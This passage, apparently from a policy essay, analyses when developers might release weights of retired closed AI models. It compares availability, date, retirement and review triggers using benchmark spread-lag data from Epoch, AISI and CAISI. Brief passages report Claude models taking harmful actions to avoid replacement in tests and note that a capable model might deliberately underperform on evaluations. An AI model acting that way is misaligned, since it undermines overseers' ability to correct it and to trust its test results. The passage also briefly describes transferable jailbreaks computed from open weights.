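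These reasons apply unevenly to AI. If a thief published the weights of a retired model, the company's confirmation that they were genuine would add little, since anyone could run the file and compare its answers with records of the original. But the worry about incentives would be at least as strong, because thieves would know that publishing stolen weights could oblige the company to release them officially.

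An official release would also spread the model further. Cloud companies that refuse to host stolen weights would host a lawful copy, and businesses would build products on it. Even so, the difference may be small for someone who already intends to break the law. Restrictions on who may use published weights are hard to enforce, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 as an example. People can keep sharing the files with one another whatever the developer wants.

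### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues also developed the availability argument into a method for judging open models. They ask about marginal risk, meaning the extra risk that society faces because of open models, compared with closed models, older technology or some other stated reference point. In symbols, if *H*(*A*) is the expected harm when people already have the tools in set *A*, the marginal risk of releasing a model *m* is

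*H*(*A* + *m*) − *H*(*A*)

The method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, the people who might carry it out and their resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to two kinds of misuse. In early 2024, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use AI too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models made them much easier for non-experts to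 produce, and people had already suffered clear harm.

They then examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out part of the analysis. They said this did not make the studies wrong. It also doesn't show that the risks were small, because a risk that wasn't measured could still be large.

The finding on security flaws, now dated, assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By 2026 at least one open-weight developer had become more cautious. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI cited possible misuse when it first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the full weights last.

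The added risk from fake images depends heavily on the reference point. Open image models added a lot of risk compared with Photoshop, but one more model adds little when people already have others on their laptops. Both comparisons are correct, but a government deciding whether to allow open image models at all needs the first, while a developer deciding whether to release another one will naturally prefer the second.

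Tse and colleagues accept that marginal risk is useful but complain that most evaluations still fail to measure it systematically. Their main criticism is that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even when each release looks acceptable by itself. They want developers to review periodically whether the overall trend has changed what is safe to publish.

They also use the comparison more modestly than an availability trigger would, to decide how closely to examine a model. A model that exceeds the best closed models gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that equals them gets standard tests, and one well below them gets lighter checks. The NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, likewise urged audits especially for closed models that are more capable than the advanced ones already widely available. Neither proposal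 would release a model automatically because similar ones are available.

Kapoor and colleagues would probably not object, since they say their method is not a complete rule for release decisions. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits or count what people lose when a model stays closed. It also can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, or make developers coordinate.

### Ten developers who follow one another

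Suppose ten developers have similar closed models, and each has promised to publish its own as soon as a comparable one is public. None of them publishes until one developer goes first, perhaps because it has misjudged the danger, and then the other nine follow.

If ten developers have models with the same capability, the least cautious one determines when that capability is released. If each has a 10% chance in a given year of wrongly concluding that release is safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one will make this mistake that year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. *Beyond the Binary* observes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

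If the ten models are identical, the last nine releases may do little extra damage. But real models differ, so "comparable" has to allow some difference. Suppose each developer may publish a model up to 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous public one, and all ten use the full allowance in turn. After ten releases the danger has grown by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although each release added only 5% to the previous level.

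A fixed reference point would stop small increases from adding up. If no release could be more than 10% above the level of danger on a set date, the first developer could publish but the second could not, because its model would be 10.25% above that level. The ban on evading an export control through a series of small sales has the same purpose.

But a fixed reference point restrains only the developers that accept it. If a company outside the agreement publishes a far more capable model, the others must either move the reference point or keep models closed even though everyone can already get the same capability elsewhere. The agreement could require a review before the reference point is moved, so that someone would at least have to say publicly how much the danger had grown.

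### The same average score

Developers usually compare models by their scores on standard tests. An average can hide the skill that led the developer to keep a model closed, as in this invented example:

| Skill | Archived closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 60 | 80 |
| Programming | 70 | 80 |
| Translation | 60 | 80 |
| Advice on making toxic chemicals | 90 | 40 |
| Average | 70 | 70 |

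A trigger based on the average would open the archived model, although no open-weight model came close to its most dangerous skill.

In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Beyond the Binary* notes that an updated version of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests. The paper treats the two models as functionally similar but concedes that these tests do not match Anthropic's undisclosed measures of risk. The scores therefore do not show whether R1 was as dangerous as Opus 4 or much less so.

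The export rules are better because they require the substitute to match the controlled item in whatever attribute led the government to control it. If an archived model was closed because of its knowledge of chemistry, the certifier should compare that knowledge with the open model's. Tse and colleagues would also have testers retrain a model to bring out its most harmful abilities, since users of published weights can do the same. For a fair comparison, testers would need to do this to both models. If only the archived model has had its safeguards removed, the open one will look safer than it is.

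Someone also has to run those tests. Forkast, a news site, reports that a US framework for reviewing advanced models covers closed models but would leave the same ability unreviewed in an open-weight model. If so, officials will know a lot about the model they might allow a company to release, but fairly little about the open-weight model whose availability is supposed to make that release harmless.

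### A substitute that few people can use

People may be able to download a model without being able to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates what it cost in early 2025 to run two large open-weight models on one's own equipment. Even in a reduced-precision form, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight specialised chips, costing about $200,000. DeepSeek v3 needed eight newer chips, costing about $256,000. Neither figure includes the servers.

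Suppose an archived model can run on a laptop, but its only open equivalent needs a quarter of a million dollars' worth of chips. Releasing the archived model could greatly help a lone amateur but would make almost no difference to a foreign intelligence service, which could already afford the chips. Tse and colleagues account for this in their test by calling the added risk minimal if the capability is already "cheap and accessible" elsewhere.

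Cost is a weaker barrier than those prices suggest, because people can rent chips by the hour. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one. Solaiman and colleagues mention small versions of DeepSeek's R1 that run on a personal computer. An expensive substitute may therefore become cheap, but the certifier should wait until it does before certifying that the capability is available elsewhere.

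Access through a company's own service is an even poorer substitute for published weights, because the company still controls that access. Under the export rules, an item ordinarily doesn't count as available to friendly countries if buyers can get it only under a licence from a government that cooperates with US controls. By the same reasoning, a rival's closed service should not trigger the release of an archived model, however capable the service is.

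Some substitutes are illegal. If the only comparable model is a stolen one that criminals sell to each other, a determined criminal can get it, but most people can't or won't. A certifier could treat the stolen model the way a government treats a leak, as a reason to review the closed model but not to release it.

### A developer's own releases

A company could also meet the condition through its own releases. Suppose it publishes a modest model in January. In June it cites that model as proof that a slightly stronger one is no longer exclusive, and in December it cites the June release to justify a third, even though no competitor has released anything. The result resembles the case of the ten developers, except that one company controls every step and the pace.

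The export rules deal with this by requiring a foreign source. An American manufacturer cannot cite its own sales as evidence, but a report that the foreign manufacturer has no financial or administrative link with a US company is useful. A rule for archived models could similarly count only models from unconnected developers.

A harder case is a model that a rival has trained on the closed model's answers. The rival's model might not exist without the original, and such dependence is relevant in export control, where an exporter who claims foreign availability should disclose how far the foreign item relies on US technology. But once the rival has published its model's weights, people can use them regardless of where the capability came from. So there is little reason to ignore the copy unless the original developer helped make it, perhaps by selling the answers on generous terms. In that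 case, the copy looks much more like one of the developer's own releases.

### No longer exclusive or no longer harmful

All these tests measure whether an item is exclusive. Whether it is harmful is a separate question:

| | Available elsewhere | Not available elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | A poison recipe on many websites | An unpublished poison recipe |
| **Harmless** | A popular old cookbook | A clerk's private notes on the weather |

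An availability trigger opens everything in the left-hand column, while a trigger based on harm opens everything in the bottom row. Only the availability trigger opens the widely published recipe, and only the harm trigger opens the clerk's notes.

The case for opening the recipe assumes that one more copy changes nothing. That may be true now but not later. If the websites take the recipe down, an official copy in an open archive will become the easiest one to find. An archive can close the file again, but a developer cannot take back model weights it has published. The danger can also grow as circumstances change, as the French senators feared with the plans of the Zoé reactor.

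An availability trigger can also keep too much closed. Nobody else will ever write the clerk's notes, so the trigger will never open them. An archived model might be in a similar position if researchers valued it for odd habits of speech or reasoning that no other developer had reason to copy. A more distinctive model would stay closed longer, even if it had become too weak to hurt anyone.

The potential harm from opening a model can also fall without any rival release. A developer might close a model because it is good at breaking into a certain operating system. Once companies have repaired the flaws or replaced the system, that skill is of little use to an attacker, whether or not an open-weight model has it. Tse and colleagues account for this by including society's defences when they set a limit on risk, so the same capability can be too dangerous to publish in one year and acceptable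 in another.

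## How fast AI capabilities spread, and the dates each rule would give

Under an availability trigger, when an archived model opens depends on how quickly other developers publish models that can do the same things. Several organisations now measure this spread lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Their figures make it possible to work out when particular models would have opened under each kind of rule.

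### Measuring the lag with one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. It estimates both how hard each test is and how able each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

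To measure the lag, for each day Epoch finds the open-weight model with the highest score so far, then looks back for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.60. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.45. By score alone, the open model is about five months behind.

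Open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, according to Epoch's main figure, which allows for error in the scores. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as level if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the average would be six months.

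In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag since January 2023 at three months. The lag seems to have grown a little, though the evidence is thin. In points, the gap went from about 7 to 8, but the later estimate's margin of error runs from 7 to 11.

The 5% test is reasonable for describing a trend but too lenient for a release condition, because an open model can pass it even when it is probably worse than the closed one. Published weights can't be recalled, so a certifier should be very confident that the open model is as good before publishing the closed model's weights.

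### Other ways of measuring it

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models in one dangerous skill, breaking into computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model in the paper was Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026.

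CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also examined GLM-5.2. It judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On these figures, dangerous cyber skills took about two months less to spread than general ability.

Epoch AI's results suggest the opposite order. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months for cyber skills, longer than Epoch's estimate of four months for general ability. The two figures cover different periods and different models, so neither ordering is certain.

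Even for a single model, the lag depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different combined score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and found GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind a closed model with an equal score. CAISI's overall comparison puts the lag at about six months.

| Measured by | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
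| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 if the score must be higher |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

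A certifier could move an opening date by several months by choosing which measure to use. That would matter a lot to a company guarding a new product, but it is a small difference compared with closure periods of ten or twenty-five years.

The lag is longer if the open model must run on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. Someone who cannot afford a rack of specialised chips may therefore wait several months longer than a company that can.

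### Opening dates for three models

The comparison below uses OpenAI's GPT-4 and two models that Anthropic has retired, Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4. If *S* is a model's index score, the availability date of a closed model *c* is

*M*(*c*) = the earliest release date of any open-weight model *o* with *S*(*o*) ≥ *S*(*c*)

GPT-4 scores 125.96 and Claude 3 Opus 126.97. The strongest open-weight models came close to both scores during the spring of 2024, and then one passed them:

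| Open-weight model | Released | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | 18 April 2024 | 122.65 | 120.47 to 126.55 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 124.41 | 120.71 to 128.71 |
| Qwen2-72B | 7 June 2024 | 125.71 | 122.38 to 129.93 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 23 July 2024 | 129.05 | 126.47 to 133.63 |

Both closed models have an availability date of 23 July 2024, set by Llama 3.1-405B. Claude Opus 4 scores 143.37, and its match is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that came out on 25 July 2025 and scores 145.81. These are the latest possible dates on the current scores, because any earlier open model with a high enough score would make the dates earlier.

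The retirement dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The table has none for GPT-4, so we can tell whether availability or retirement came first only for the Claude models.

| Rule | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 22 May 2025 |
| 5 years after release | March 2028 | February 2029 | May 2030 |
| 10 years after release | March 2033 | February 2034 | May 2035 |
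| 25 years after release | March 2048 | February 2049 | May 2050 |
| Retirement | – | 5 January 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
| Equal score in an open-weight model | By 23 July 2024 | By 23 July 2024 | By 25 July 2025 |
| Time from release to equal score | 16 months | 5 months | 2 months |

Epoch dates this version of Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024 but its publication to 4 March, so even a rule of "five years from release" would leave the opening day unclear.

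Open models took sixteen months to match GPT-4, far longer than Epoch's average lag of three months for the period. Epoch looks back from the best open model of each day, with an allowance for error, while an archive would have to follow one closed model forward until an open model equalled it. The average lag is therefore a poor guide to when any particular model will open.

By late April 2026, the best open-weight model scored at least 25 points higher than GPT-4, about three times the gap between the best open and closed models. A five-year closure period would still keep GPT-4 closed for almost two more years. The fastest-fading file in the half-life example also stayed closed long after it was fit to open, though the comparison is limited because a score measures ability, not sensitivity.

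### How far the match dates could move

The dates in the last rows look more exact than they are. Qwen2-72B scored a quarter of a point below GPT-4, whose margin of error runs from 121.50 to 133.96. If Epoch had scored Qwen2-72B a quarter of a point higher, the availability date would have been six weeks earlier.

The choice of version matters more. OpenAI released a second version of GPT-4 in June 2023, and it scores 121.80, about four points below the first. Llama 3-70B had passed that score by 18 April 2024. A release condition that named only "GPT-4" would therefore have two possible dates three months apart.

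Scores also change when Epoch updates the index. In the October 2025 edition, Claude Opus 4 scored 138.27 without extended reasoning, and an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.63. The updated R1 came out on 28 May 2025, six days after Opus 4. In the May 2026 edition, which gives Opus 4 one score for all its settings, R1 is slightly behind and the date of the match moves to late July. An archive that relied on the earlier edition could have published the weights and then learned that the condition had not been met. A rule should name the edition, or require the match to hold in two successive editions.

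A very cautious certifier could wait until the open model's whole margin of error lay above the closed model's. DeepSeek's original R1 passed that test for both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 20 January 2025. No open-weight model had passed it for Claude Opus 4 by late May 2026. The top of Claude Opus 4's margin is 150.37, and although Kimi K2.6 scores higher than that, the bottom of its margin is 148.44.

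This test is probably too strict, because errors in the index tend to push the scores of similar models in the same direction. Epoch avoids the problem by comparing two models within each recalculation. A certifier could use the same method and require the open model to win in 95% of the recalculations instead of 5%.

### Whether availability came before retirement

By score alone, it did for Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4, and the same is true of two other models that Anthropic has retired:

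| Model | Released | Equalled by | Retired | From match to retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 23 July 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 17 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 28 May 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 25 July 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 11 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 25 July 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |

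R1 narrowly matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 142.19 to 142.03. If R1 had fallen short, Qwen3 would have passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet two months later, still well before Claude's retirement. Under the most cautious test, only Claude 3 Opus had clearly been matched before it retired. On that test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet retired before it was matched, and it is uncertain whether the two Opus 4 models were matched before they retired.

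Claude Opus 4.1 is the strangest case because an open-weight model had reached its score eleven days before it went on sale. If an availability trigger applied to models still in service, Anthropic would have had to publish its new product on the day it launched. No company is likely to accept that, so the trigger would have to wait until retirement. If *R* is the retirement date, the model would then open at

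max(*R*, *M*)

For all four models this date is *R*, so Anthropic would have had to publish each model's weights on the day it withdrew the model. The comparison with open models would have changed nothing. An availability trigger based on a general score is in practice a retirement trigger whenever models stay in service longer than the spread lag. These four were in service for 12 to 22 months.

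The company chooses the retirement date, much as a French ministry can choose when to declare a fort out of use. The date is also ambiguous, because Anthropic's dates cover the platforms it operates, while Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own schedules for the same models. Subscribers could also still use Claude 3 Opus after its formal retirement. A rule that sets release "on retirement" should name the service that has to end.

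Waiting for an equal model that runs on a home computer would make little difference for Claude 3 Opus. Microsoft's small Phi-4, which scores 131.15 and fits on a single gaming graphics card when compressed, came out in December 2024, more than a year before Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch's estimated lag of a year or less gives a date no later than May 2026, a few weeks before retirement. That gap is too small to tell which would have come first.

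### When an equal score is misleading

The index can make open models look better than they are. Epoch reports evidence that they do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. That work can raise a model's scores more than its underlying skill. If so, open models would match the archived model later than the table shows, and the trigger would release it too soon.

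Epoch also leaves out models without enough public results, and the leading companies do not always release their most capable systems, so the average lag looks shorter than it is. This matters less for an archived model that was once on sale, because archivists need to know only when others caught up with that model, not with its owner's unreleased systems.

Test conditions can make results too high or too low. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate their abilities.

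The same number of tokens also costs much more with some models than with others. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times and keep the most successful attempt. Repeated attempts won't help if the model can never complete a particular step, but they could make a weaker open model more useful than its average performance suggests.

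Safeguards can also make the comparison misleading. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but usually complied after a few more tries. An open model may therefore be more useful to a criminal than a higher-scoring closed one whose developer monitors requests. If the company publishes the closed model's weights, people can run it without that monitoring, which is another reason to test both models without their safeguards.

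The most serious problem is that perhaps nobody has tested the skill that matters. AISI warns that its results support conclusions only about cyber skills. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the US models it used for comparison. This shows that GLM-5.2 answers more of these questions, but not that its answers are as good.

### The same exercise for hacking

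AISI's comparison does not include the three models in the main table, so a test based on cyber skills has to use newer ones. If open models took 6 to 10 months to match Claude Opus 4, as they typically did for the leading closed models in 2025, they would have matched it between November 2025 and March 2026, at least almost three months before its retirement. This estimate is rough, and a lag measured for the leading models may not apply to Claude Opus 4.

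AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 with open models on short tasks and longer exercises. The short tasks test separate skills, such as finding a flaw in a website, at levels from novice to expert. The longer exercises require a model to plan and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One exercise, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

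| What an open model must equal | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General index score | By 20 April 2026 (Kimi K2.6) | Not by late May 2026 |
| Short cyber tasks | 24 April 2026 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | June 2026 (GLM-5.2) |
| Long simulated attack | June 2026 (GLM-5.2) | Not by AISI's July 2026 report |
| Earliest retirement that Anthropic plans | 24 November 2026 | 5 February 2027 |

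Opus 4.5 would satisfy all three versions of the trigger before it retires. The general score and the short tasks give almost the same date. The long attack, which is closer to what a company would fear, gives a date only about two months later.

The case of Opus 4.6 shows why the wording matters more. GLM-5.2 matched it on short tasks in June, but on "The Last Ones" it kept pace only up to the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A certifier who relied on the short tasks would conclude that the capability was available elsewhere, but one who relied on the whole attack would not. AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also lack active defenders, so success in them does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

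Open models may take longer to catch up next time. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI had seen, and AISI does not assume that open models will repeat them. AISI and CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, a news site, Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at developing attacks on software but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin and could not reach the hardest levels. CAISI had earlier found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

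Developers can also slow the spread, though so far they haven't slowed it much. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 held back the weights for only two weeks. An archive that wanted to open a comparable closed model would have had to wait that much longer.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. A skill like this can spread while the harm it causes is still rising. Under an availability trigger, that model would still be a reason to release another with the same skill, unless the certifier also had to estimate the marginal risk of doing so.

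## Which release condition would suit an archived AI model

AI developers have already made promises about old models that amount to release conditions, though usually vague ones. These promises show what companies will commit to, and how well a commitment holds when the company itself certifies that the condition has been met.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic has promised the least, saying on its page of retired models only that it hopes to make them publicly available again "at some point". It comes closest to a condition in its preservation commitments, where it considers keeping select models available after retirement as it reduces the cost and complexity of doing so. A company could turn that into a proper event trigger by naming a figure, such as a monthly cost per model. The trigger would depend on money, not danger, which is reasonable if "available" means that Anthropic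 would run the models itself, as the mention of cost suggests.

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early model that could write fluent paragraphs, in four sizes. The smallest came first, and larger ones followed in May, August and November, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, the gaps left time to analyse risks and benefits as model size increased.

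In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI planned to publish the last and largest version of the model in a few months. This version had 1,558 million parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. The plan could change if a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version gave reason to. This combined an approximate date with a review that could stop the release, and the model would be released by default.

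OpenAI kept to the plan and, in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. It added that determined people could replicate such models, and several outside researchers had already done so in whole or in part. An availability trigger might therefore have opened GPT-2 at about the same time.

The evidence for safety was thin, though. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It had also found text from larger models harder to detect, so the lack of observed misuse of one size was only partial evidence that the next was safe. *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. This mattered little for GPT-2, but a few months without observed misuse would be a poor reason to publish a model that can break into computers.

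Elon Musk's company xAI has made the most explicit promises about old models. In February 2025, The Independent quoted Musk as saying that xAI would open the previous version of its Grok model once the next was "fully out". He expected to open Grok 2 when Grok 3 was "mature and stable", probably within a few months. xAI published Grok 2's weights in August, six months after it launched Grok 3 and about six weeks after it launched Grok 4.

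By Musk's own rule, Grok 3 should have been the next model to be released at that point. He instead set a date about six months away, according to *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (Dey, 2025). As the six months ran out, someone on X asked about Grok 3 and Musk replied "Yes". *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (TechBriefly, 2026) treated the reply as fulfilling the pledge, but xAI had apparently not published the weights by November 2026.

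| Statement | Trigger | Certifier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on the largest GPT-2, August 2019 | "A few months", unless misuse or a partner's findings changed the plan | OpenAI | Open since November 2019 |
| Musk on Grok 2, February 2025 | Grok 3 "mature and stable" | Musk | Open since August 2025 |
| Musk on Grok 3, August 2025 | About six months | None needed | Apparently still closed in November 2026 |
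| Anthropic on its past models, 2026 | None | None | Weights closed |

Musk's promise seems to have failed even though it had the plainest date. The seal on the King recordings held because the government had to persuade a court to change it, whereas Musk did not have to persuade anyone.

A promise should also identify the exact version of the model, because a name alone can be ambiguous. A rule naming only "GPT-4", for example, would have two possible opening dates. Musk announced that xAI had opened "Grok 2.5", but the download page, xAI's *Grok 2*, describes the files as Grok 2, a model that the company trained and used in 2024.

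### Hosted access and published weights

A developer can reopen an archived model by running it again on its own machines (hosted access) or by publishing the weights. The results can be very different, as Claude 3 Opus and Grok 2 show.

Claude 3 Opus is easier for most people to use than Grok 2, even though Anthropic has never published the weights of Claude 3 Opus and anyone may download Grok 2. Any paying subscriber can use Claude 3 Opus. Grok 2's files take up about 500 gigabytes, and the model needs eight specialised chips with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. Its download page shows 9,066 downloads in a month and lists no outside company that runs the model for others.

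Published weights still offer things that hosted access can't. Solaiman and colleagues point out that people who run their own copy always have the same version and don't depend on a supplier. A researcher repeating an experiment in 2035 needs both. Hosted access lasts only while the company wants it to, and Anthropic has not committed to keeping other retired models available the way it has kept Claude 3 Opus.

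A company can grant access to a model casually if it can end that access later. Haggstrom recalls in *On model weight preservation* that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after a public outcry. Nobody had written a release condition for GPT-4o, and none was needed, because OpenAI could withdraw the model again.

Hosted access therefore needs only a light condition, such as enough demand to cover the cost, while publishing the weights needs a much stricter one. A company that promises only to make a model "available again" should say whether it means hosted access or published weights.

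### Reasons that the spread of capabilities does not remove

Suppose an open-weight model equals an archived model at every skill. The developer might still have good reasons to keep the archived weights closed:

| Reason for closure | What would end it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised personal data | Nobody can extract private facts that are not already lawfully public | Attempts at extraction, checked against the training data |
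| Trade secrets | The developer has stopped using the methods, or rivals have published them | An auditor's comparison with current models and published research |
| Attacks that carry over to current models | Related models have retired, or the old weights give attackers no extra help | Attacks built on the old weights and tried on current models |
| The model's own interests | A reasoned finding that publication would not wrong the model | Interviews with the model and research on whether models have experiences |

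A language model can memorise passages from its training text. If someone supplies the right opening words, it may continue with a real person's address or medical history. A company that hosts the model can block such answers, but people with the weights can try as many openings as they like. A rival open-weight model makes this risk irrelevant only if it has memorised the same passage.

Archival privacy rules would suit AI models badly. If a model had memorised one line about a woman of 20, a rule of 100 years from birth would keep the whole model closed for 80 years. The developer can't black out the line, because it isn't stored in one place in the weights. Testers would have to judge how easily someone could extract the line and how much harm it could do. A shop's telephone number would not matter, but a private chatbot conversation in the training data could matter a great deal.

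Trade secrets probably fade most predictably. Weights reveal a model's size and design, and a rival can use them to train a cheaper imitation. xAI dealt with this partly through Grok 2's licence, which allows free research and non-commercial use but forbids using the model to develop or train other large models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. xAI had released an older model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to its page *grok-1*. Licences are hard to enforce, though, and *Beyond the Binary* cites an allegation that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models despite an explicit prohibition.

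A more technical problem is that releasing an old model's weights could help people attack newer models. Someone who has the weights can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a request weaken the model's refusals. The resulting requests sometimes work on other models too, and a company's newest model may resemble its older ones more than it resembles a rival's. French law handles a similar problem by keeping the plans of an abandoned fort closed while another fort of the same design is in use.

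Testers could measure how much more the archived weights would help attackers than the open-weight models already available. Suppose attacks built on the archived weights succeed against a current model 9% of the time, and attacks built on the best open-weight model succeed 8% of the time. Publishing the archived weights would then give attackers little extra help. If the figures were 30% and 8%, the developer should wait.

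The model's own interests are the hardest reason to assess. Anthropic calls risks to the welfare of its models the most speculative of its concerns about retirement. Publication would let anyone run copies of a model, retrain it and use it in ways the developer forbids, which could matter morally if models have experiences or preferences. Haggstrom, who criticizes Anthropic's policy, agrees that this possibility deserves some precaution.

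Anthropic now interviews models when it retires them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers about its retirement were generally neutral and included a request for better support for users attached to it. Claude 3 Opus's answers included a hope that its "spark" would "endure in some form". Neither of Anthropic's accounts of these interviews mentions a question about publishing the model's weights. Anthropic warns that the context of an interview, or a model's trust in the company, can bias the answers.

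An interview is thus weak evidence, and it could favour publication as easily as closure. Archivists try to limit a donor's wishes to a fixed time or a specific event, and it might help to treat a model's stated wish the same way. But a model's wish for closure would carry more weight if there were better evidence that models have experiences, whereas trade secrets only become a weaker reason for closure with age.

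Anthropic also preserves weights because it hopes that gentler retirements will make models less likely to take harmful actions to avoid replacement. In tests, some Claude models took such actions when they had no other recourse. Haggstrom objects that if a company has to choose its policies to avoid provoking an AI, it should not have developed and deployed that AI. His objection would apply equally to a promise of publication made to reassure a model.

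### Each trigger by itself

A fixed date would let outsiders hold a company to its promise. For a model of modest ability, five years after retirement would probably be cautious enough, since open-weight models matched GPT-4 in sixteen months. But the developer must choose the date before anyone knows everything the model can do. Haggstrom recalls that people were still finding new abilities in GPT-4 months after its launch. If researchers found a dangerous skill in the fourth year and the date were unconditional, the company would still have to publish the model in the fifth. If the company could postpone the date, outsiders would again have to rely on its goodwill.

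The nearest equivalent to the end of a weapons programme is the retirement of the model, or of the last model related to it. Retirements are easy to verify, and Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice. Waiting for the last related model to retire would also deal with attacks that carry over between related models. But retirement does not reduce a model's dangerous skills, and a company that regretted its promise to release a model could keep a token service running for one customer and argue that the model had never retired.

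The advantage of a review trigger is that someone examines the model itself. Reviewers can look for unexpected skills and weigh privacy against the value of research. They may also be slow, overcautious or dependent on the company, as the reviews of the Kennedy records showed. Failing to find a skill also doesn't prove that the model lacks it, and Haggstrom points out that a capable enough model might deliberately do badly on tests. A retired model is at least more familiar than a new one, since the public has used it for a year or more, but the public could not retrain it to bring out hidden abilities.

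An availability trigger follows the spread of skills, so it can open a harmless model much sooner than a cautious date would. But it deals only with the danger from capabilities and does not address the other four reasons for closure. It can also exclude distinctive models such as Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic kept available partly because of its character. A certifier can avoid this by comparing only dangerous skills, since a model's character is not why it was closed.

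### A combined rule

The following rule uses parts of all four triggers. It is an illustration, and the periods in it are guesses.

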